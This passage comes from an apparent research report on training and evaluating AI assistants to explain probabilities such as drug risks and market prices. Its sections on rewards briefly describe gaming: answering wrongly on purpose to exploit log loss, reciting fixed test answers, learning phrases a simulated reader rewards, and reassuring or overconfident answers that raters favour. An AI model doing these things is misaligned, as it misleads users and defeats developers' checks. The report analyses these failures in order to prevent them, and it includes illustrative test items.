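Newer models have only partly closed that gap. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), two small models trained with a newer method scored 0.82 and 0.83. Prompting requires no training, but in *MetaFaith* (2025) it raised scores by 0.2 at most, and the best prompt differed from model to model.

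Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a numerical confidence q with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability as q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

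With log loss, this reward would sometimes be higher if the model answered wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. Log loss is still an option when an assistant explains a trial, because the assistant can't choose how often patients bleed.

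Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. On questions like those in training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with their reward and 37 with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap grew to 21 points with their reward and 46 with ordinary training.

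Several 2026 papers revise this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, before it answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, points out that a right answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing, the same as a wrong one. One of its remedies cuts the confidence penalty to a third of its usual weight, so every right answer earns at least two-thirds of a point and no wrong answer earns more than zero.

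### From the model's confidence to an outside probability

All these methods train a model to express how confident it is in its own answers. They could help an assistant tell users when it may be misremembering a trial, but they don't teach it to explain a 3% risk of bleeding found in that trial.

Applying them unchanged to outside probabilities could even be dangerous. In Eikema and colleagues' table of phrases, anything up to 10% becomes "It is impossible". That may be tolerable for a low-confidence trivia answer, but a developer who used the same table for the heart drug's 3% risk of a serious bleed would tell patients that it can't happen.

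To train a model to explain outside probabilities, a developer would need to collect sources such as trial results, weather forecasts and contract prices, and record the event, group, period and number for each. The assistant would explain one of them to an imaginary user. A reader who had seen only the explanation would then answer questions about the world. For the heart drug, the questions might ask how many of 100 people taking it bleed within a year, how many bleed without it, and whether the figures apply to an 82-year-old. The reward would be higher the closer the reader's answers were to what the trial supports.

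The closest existing method may be the "belief-only training" in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). A model sees some evidence and states a probability, and the reward is highest when that matches the known correct probability. This trains the model to reach the right number, but not to explain it. The paper also tests a reward for choosing the best action. Rewarding explanations by the choices readers make would be less precise, because a reader who would accept any risk below 10% makes the same choice whether they believe the risk is 3% or 8%.

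A developer could also adjust the wording without retraining the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary that records how confident each phrase sounds and how much interpretations of it vary. A program looks up phrases that match a target confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. The target could also be a probability from a trial.

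But the dictionary's ratings come from language models, which rate some words differently from people. A table compiled by Duan and colleagues would be a better starting point, because it covers 115 phrases with an average of 336 human ratings each. They then adjusted the values to show how often a model is right when it uses each phrase. The adjusted values help people judge the model's answers, but an assistant explaining a risk should use the original human values, because its readers don't know the adjusted ones.

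Changing the reward may not be enough if the model never produces the right kind of explanation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values the model produces. A model that always gives 90% or 95% can't learn that 40% would have received a higher reward. Similarly, an assistant that never writes "of 107 women who test positive, about 8 have cancer" can't be rewarded for it. The developer would first have to show it examples, as Band and colleagues did with their merged paragraphs.

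### What doesn't need training

Some of the work is better left to ordinary software. A calculator can reliably work out cumulative probabilities and convert betting odds. For an event contract, the assistant should fetch the resolution rule, the bid, the ask and the time, because prices change after a model is trained.

A fixed template can handle much of the wording too:

> Of 100 people like [group] who [condition] for [period], about [number] have [event] and [the rest] don't.

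A program fills the gaps from a record of the source. If the record doesn't give the period, the program can stop and prompt for it, whereas a language model might write a fluent sentence without it. Stating both sides also uses the standard form that kept models' advice steady when a question was reworded. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes a similar approach for weather warnings, giving a language model only a few structured values from the forecast so that anyone could check its text against them. The paper leaves the plain-language warnings to future work.

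Templates have limits. A template could correctly report that 3 in 100 trial participants had a serious bleed but omit that the user is 82 and has bled before. Very small risks need a different denominator, and a price with a wide spread may not be worth converting to a probability. Tools also help only if the assistant recognizes when to use them.

It would make sense for software to supply the numbers and the sentence that states them, and for training to teach the assistant when to call the software, which caveats to add and how to answer follow-up questions. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models chose words no better when they had the summary figures, so better inputs alone won't fix word choice.

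### When the simulated reader is too good with numbers

A simulated reader may understand explanations that confuse people. In the mammogram example, an assistant might give only the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. A simulated reader that knows Bayes' rule infers a 7.5% chance of cancer, so the distortion is zero. If a person infers 80%, the distortion is 0.725², or 0.53. Training with the simulated reader would not teach the assistant to explain the result in counts.

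Plenty of evidence shows that simulated people can be unrealistically capable. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), most of the people simulated by some models knew that aluminium melts at exactly 660°C. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) found that a model playing patients overestimated how well people understood long hospital discharge summaries. In a numerical example from Petridis and colleagues, people's average ratings for "likely" and "unlikely", which seem to be opposites, add up to 85%, while models' ratings add up to about 96%.

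*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) argues that a model told to play someone who struggles with numbers may find the same tasks harder that such people do, but is unlikely to show how much harder they are. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), giving models detailed surveys and interviews with the people they were imitating roughly halved most of the errors. Neither this information nor further training measurably reduced the models' tendency to be too rational in economic games.

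Readers' prior beliefs also matter. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had 391 people in Britain read online comments about three topics, such as universal basic income, and asked six models to predict each person's opinion afterwards. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes of opinion than people actually made. Describing each person's age, background and personality didn't consistently improve the predictions, which were reasonably accurate on average only when the models were given the person's starting opinion. The study tested opinions rather than probabilities, but a patient who already believes that a drug is dangerous may be just as hard to simulate.

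The results of Band and colleagues and of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues show that a simulated reader can still be useful, though their tasks may have been unusually suitable for one. Band and colleagues argue that reading isn't fundamentally hard, because when a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to pick out the right one. A patient who has to combine a base rate with a false positive rate has a much harder task.

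One remedy is to train a simulated reader on human decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulator on about 21,000 real decisions by people who had seen a text and an explanation of it. Even a perfect simulator could have predicted only 72.9% of the individual decisions, because people who read the same thing often chose differently. The trained simulator therefore predicts the share of people who will make each choice. Developers also need that share when half of an explanation's readers misunderstand it.

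A model may also learn odd phrases that score well with the simulated reader but mean little to people. Band and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its earlier writing. The penalty limits the problem but can't correct a simulated reader that predicts people's answers poorly from the start, so developers would still need to compare its answers with those of human readers.

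### Answers that only repeat the number

Under the simple reward, "30%" could score better than "3 in 10". A reader who copies "30%" has zero distortion, compared with 0.0004 for a reader who remembers 32%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the assistant says who the 30% refers to or what period it covers. The studies of training don't report this failure for medical risks, but it follows from the reward.

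The simplest fix is to ask the reader questions they couldn't answer from the number alone, such as how many people bleed without the drug. The questions should also vary. If they were always the same five, the assistant could learn to recite those five answers to every user, even one who asked only about the chance of rain tomorrow.

### What human raters reward

Developers also train assistants on people's ratings, usually by asking which of two answers is better. Raters who don't know the source can't tell when an answer distorts it, so they may reward an answer for sounding sure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than the models they started from. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to raters penalising expressions of doubt. Raters may also favour longer answers, since Steyvers and colleagues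 found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers.

There is less evidence that raters prefer reassurance about risks, but it is plausible. "There's no need to worry" is pleasant to read, and a rater who isn't taking the drug has no reason to check whether it's true. The study of prenatal tests also found that people can like an explanation without understanding it.

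Raters could instead read one answer and write down what they think the risk is. Their ratings would still help judge tone, but the developer would have to weight them carefully against distortion. Suppose raters give a reassuring answer 0.75 out of 1 and a careful one 0.70, and the squared distortions are 0.04 and 0.0004. Subtracting the squared distortion from the rating gives 0.71 for the reassuring answer and just under 0.70 for the careful one, so training would favour the reassuring answer. If the squared distortion counts ten times as much, the scores are 0.35 and just under 0.70, so training would favour the careful answer.

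## Testing whether explanations work

A developer who has trained an assistant using a simulated reader can't use the same reader to check the result, because the assistant may have learned phrases that only that reader understands. A separate test suite could have four parts. The first checks whether an answer contains the right facts, the second whether answers agree with one another, and the third whether the assistant can explain a market price. In the fourth, people read an answer and report what they believe. This part costs the most, so a developer might run the first three on every new version and the fourth only on versions that pass.

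### Layer one: the facts

For the heart drug, the tester could give the assistant a summary of the trial and the question, "I've just been prescribed this. How likely is a serious bleed?" The answer should keep four things:

| Item | Correct content |
|---|---|
| Event | A serious bleed |
| Period | Within a year |
| Condition | Taking the drug |
| Number | 3%, or 3 in 100 |

An answer passes only if it includes all four items and gets none of them wrong. An item counts as included if the user supplied it in the question. "About 3% of people on the drug had a serious bleed" fails if the question didn't give the period, because the answer leaves it out. Averaging the scores for each item would hide this mistake, since an assistant that never gave the period could still score 75%.

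A simple program can find "3%" but may not recognise that "over 12 months" means within a year, so developers often use another language model as a judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 healthcare studies that did this. The model judges agreed most with human experts on structured tasks such as checking clinical documents, with scores of 0.82 to 0.93 out of 1. On complex reasoning, agreement fell as low as 0.47, partly because doctors disagree with each other about such cases. Checking an answer for four listed items is a structured task, so a model judge should do fairly well.

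A judge can agree with a careful human on most answers and still miss every error. Suppose 5 of 100 answers give the false positive rate of a mammogram as 92.5% when it is 10%, and the other 95 answers are correct. If the judge makes the same mistake and passes all 100, it agrees with the human 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. Li and colleagues warn about errors that a judge shares with the model it is judging. In 27 of the 49 studies, all the judges were GPT models, and 13 studies used no human experts to check the judge.

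A tester can measure how often an AI judge misses errors by planting known errors in half the answers and counting how many it finds. Giving the judge the trial's figures also helps, because it then doesn't have to rely on memory. A judge from a different developer may catch more errors, but not all. Most of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested assigned a higher probability to "unlikely" than people do, so a second model might miss the same misleading word.

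Even a perfect judge would pass some misleading answers. "Don't worry, only 3% of people who take the drug have a serious bleed within a year" contains all four items, but it is bad advice for an 82-year-old who has bled before.

### Layer two: agreement between answers

Some items in this layer give the assistant the same probability in different wordings. The user might mention a 3% chance of a serious bleed in one version and a 97% chance of avoiding one in another, then ask whether to call the doctor. The tester runs each version several times and calculates:

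wording effect = disagreement between versions − disagreement between repeats of the same version

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway. In the framing test by Zhang and colleagues, it leaves a wording effect of about 27 percentage points.

Other items use related probabilities. Suppose an assistant gives a minister a 30% chance of resigning by 30 June, a 25% chance of resigning by the end of the year and a 70% chance of not resigning by the end of the year. A resignation by the end of the year can't be less likely than one by 30 June, so the assistant loses 5 points. The last two answers should total 100% but total 95%, so it loses another 5. An assistant that answered 50% to all three questions would lose nothing, so a good score here means little without the other layers.

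Tests of probability words also fit in this layer, but their scores are harder to interpret. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked models to pick a word from a list of seven. With a list of five, GPT-5.4's score for likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.79, while a small DeepSeek model's rose from 0.18 to 0.39. The researchers acknowledge that picking a word differs from writing a long answer, in which a model must also explain the consequences and perhaps suggest what to do next.

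Their score can also penalise sensible caution. A model loses points for never using one of the words, so it could lose points for avoiding "virtually certain" in a conversation about cancer, where a doctor might avoid it too. GPT-5.4 came first even without this penalty, but some other models' rankings depended on its size.

### Layer three: a saved market

A live market price can change between two runs of the same test, and the right answer changes with it. A tester can fix the answer by saving a snapshot of the prices and the contract's text:

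| Part of the snapshot | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Will the minister resign by 30 June? |
| Resolution rule | Pays if the minister has left office by the end of 30 June |
| Bid and ask | 60 and 64 cents |
| Last trade | 71 cents, yesterday |
| Time saved | 3 p.m. on 2 June |

A user asks, "What are the odds that the minister announces a resignation this month?" A good answer would be, "At 3 p.m. on 2 June, the market price was about 62 cents, which suggests roughly a 62% chance that the minister will be out of office by 30 June. An announcement this month is probably more likely than that, because the minister could announce in June and leave later."

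The assistant earns one point each for giving a probability between 60% and 64%, attributing it to traders, stating the time and explaining how the contract differs from the question. It scores zero overall if it presents yesterday's 71 cents as the current price, claims that 62% of traders expect a resignation or invents a reason for the price.

The tester can then change one detail at a time. If the rule changes so that the market pays out on an announcement, the assistant should drop the caveat about leaving later. If the bid falls to 20 cents, the assistant should explain that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is too wide for a useful estimate. An assistant that gives the same answer every time isn't using the snapshot.

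The score shouldn't depend on what the minister eventually does. Invented events are safer for testing than real ones, because a newer assistant shown the July odds for France against Spain may already know that Spain won.

A live test is needed to check whether the assistant can find the right contract, fetch a current price and recognize when not to mention a market, because a snapshot can't test these skills. In a live test, the tester saves every page the assistant opens and grades the answer against those pages.

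### Layer four: real readers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its assistant explains the heart drug better than the old one. The developer recruits adults without medical training, tests their numeracy and has a computer randomly assign each of them an answer from one version. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* instead assigned people by whether their age was odd or even, and acknowledges that this protects less well against bias.

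Participants read the answer and then take a short test:

| What it tests | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Of 100 people who take the drug for a year, about how many have a serious bleed? | 3 |
| Meaning | Over five years on the drug, is the chance of a serious bleed less than 3%, about 3% or more than 3%? | More than 3% |
| Decision | Sam will take the drug only if it causes fewer than 5 extra serious bleeds a year per 100 people. Should Sam take it? | Yes |

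The decision question states what Sam wants, so the right answer doesn't depend on the reader's own attitude to risk. Another question could describe Lee, who will refuse the drug if it causes more than 5 extra bleeds per 1,000 people. Lee should refuse, so readers can't do well by always answering "yes". Each question should also offer "I don't know", to separate readers who realise they are confused and can ask again from those who are confidently wrong and probably won't.

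If readers may already know something about the topic, they should take the test before reading as well. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, did this with science news and measured both the simple improvement and a normalised one:

normalised gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

A group that goes from 40% to 70% correct has a simple gain of 30 points and a normalised gain of 0.5, because it learned half of what it didn't know. In one comparison of two article generators, the difference in normalised gain was statistically significant (p = 0.048), but the difference in simple gain was not (p = 0.695). Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results.

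### How many readers

Suppose 60% of readers of the old version pass the test, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 70%. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 0.65 is the average of the two pass rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With only 100 people per group, that chance falls to about 32%. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 people per group.

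*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports a US trial in which plain language written by people raised the share who understood how uncertain some evidence was from 21% of 86 people to 37% of 99. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 4 to 29 points, so the wording could have helped a little or a lot.

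Even 356 people per group may be too few. If everyone in a group reads the same answer, the experiment compares two answers rather than two versions of the assistant. It would be better to collect 40 answers from each version and show each one to about nine people. But readers of a bad answer tend to go wrong together, so each extra reader adds less information. If the correlation between readers of the same answer is 0.05, the group has to grow by this factor:

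1 + (9 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.4

That makes about 500 people, reading about 55 answers.

The developer also needs separate results for people who struggle with numbers, since an average could hide the fact that an explanation helps only confident readers. About a quarter of adults are at or below Level 1 on the OECD's numeracy scale, so a group of 356 would include only about 89 of them. That is enough to detect an improvement of roughly 20 points, but not 10. Recruiting more people with low numeracy would solve this.

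The numeracy test must be hard enough that participants' scores differ. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, used a single question, and all 50 participants got it right. A randomised survey about risk graphics, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, used the three-question Schwartz test and one more question on proportions. Asking people to rate themselves is less reliable than testing them. When Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested readers on medical summaries, those who considered themselves experts on the topic answered the fewest questions correctly.

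Some participants won't read the answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people suspected of using a chatbot to fill in an online survey passed a basic comprehension check 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. If a fifth of participants answer without reading, a real 10-point improvement will look like 8 points, and the experiment will need over 50% more people to detect it.

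Even a large, careful experiment leaves out some of what happens in real use. Volunteers who imagine taking a drug are less frightened than patients who have just started one, and the volunteers can't ask the assistant a follow-up question.

### Using a model in place of the reader

Simulated readers are much cheaper than people, but they usually answer more questions correctly than the readers they are meant to imitate. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used results from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, who answered 69% of reading questions correctly. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old got about 96% to 98% right. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was the least realistic. Random guessing got only 38% right but matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models.

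Adults show a similar gap when they read charts. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, people got about 65% of questions right. A model playing a poor chart reader scored 75% when it saw the charts as images and 98% when it received them as text. It often scored as well as it did when playing a skilled reader.

More detailed instructions may not do much to help a model simulate a confused reader. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests how well AI models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. The simulated patients with low health literacy are told to misread numbers, such as dosing intervals, and to nod when they are confused. Some real patients do this, but a model that has understood the text still has to guess which mistakes a real patient would make.

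Limiting what the simulated reader can remember seems to work better. Balog and Bakken's improved version could keep only a few facts from each text, which brought its scores closer to the pupils'. Soós and colleagues made their simulated reader answer from a short memory of the article, let it say "I don't know" and had it give a probability for each possible answer. Its overall mix of right, wrong and "I don't know" answers became much more like people's, but it still couldn't reliably predict which articles people would learn most from (a correlation of about 0.26).

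Simulated patients were also a poor guide to real conversations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom had a chatbot to consult. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, compared with 60.7% when a model played the patient. Results from simulated patients didn't predict which scenarios people would find easy.

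Model judges have a similar problem when they rate clarity or quality instead of checking facts. In Soós and colleagues' study, a model's ratings of articles had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues found better agreement on a narrower question, how risky an answer made an action seem. Three people's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the model's risk scores. The correlation was only 0.31 for ratings of how strongly the answer pushed the reader towards an action.

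A model simulating a reader is most useful for rejecting bad answers. If a model that reads far better than most people can't work out what period a 3% chance covers, the answer probably left it out. Real readers may still be confused by an answer the model understands.

### Trials of AI-written explanations

Guo and colleagues had 150 people without medical training read summaries of medical research, written either by people or by GPT-4. Readers rated the two kinds about equally, but they answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Of ten automatic quality scores, the only one that significantly predicted comprehension measures whether a program can answer questions from the summary, much like layer one.

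Chan and colleagues got a more favourable result with a newer model. Their 50 participants first read three summaries written by experts. For three other topics, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions and then read a summary it wrote for them. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.21 to 1.39). Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the conversation.

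Both studies suggest that developers shouldn't rely on readers' ratings. Guo and colleagues found that higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension, but Chan and colleagues found no relationship between the two.

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, chatbots given the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with people, they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, often because users had left out important details. Many users then did not include the correct suggestion in their final answers. An assistant that explains a risk well in a fixed test could therefore still fail with a user who never mentions an earlier bleed.

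Two other studies of AI-written text concern general understanding of a text rather than of a probability. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o with 18 by people. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomised trial of difficult texts simplified by Google's Gemini.

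### What remains untested

No published trial seems to have given ordinary readers an assistant's explanation of a medical risk or market price and then checked what number, group and period they took from it. Guo and colleagues asked about a study's purpose, methods and main results. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a 500-person experiment with a similar design, but it tests warnings about chatbots, for example whether a health-specific warning works better than a general one.

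Most of the models in these tests are also older than the ones people now use:

| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Readers' understanding of summaries | GPT-4 |
| Chan and colleagues | Readers' understanding after a conversation | GPT-5.2 |
| Bean and colleagues | People seeking medical advice | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | Choosing probability words | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini and seven open models |
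| Petridis and colleagues | Turning numbers into words and back | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, ten GPT models up to GPT-5.5 and six open models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advice under gain and loss wording | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL-235B |

Newer models probably have more medical knowledge than the three Bean and colleagues tested, but the researchers caution that this may not help users if the problems arise in the conversation.

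No published test seems to measure how often assistants reverse a conditional probability, give only a relative risk, or fail to ask why a user had a medical test. Layers one and two could check for all three errors without recruiting readers.

Tests of how assistants explain market prices may be just as scarce. Prem and Kshirsagar examined whether chatbots direct people to betting sites, and other researchers have scored models' own forecasts. Neither kind of test shows whether an assistant can read a resolution rule and explain it to someone who has never traded.
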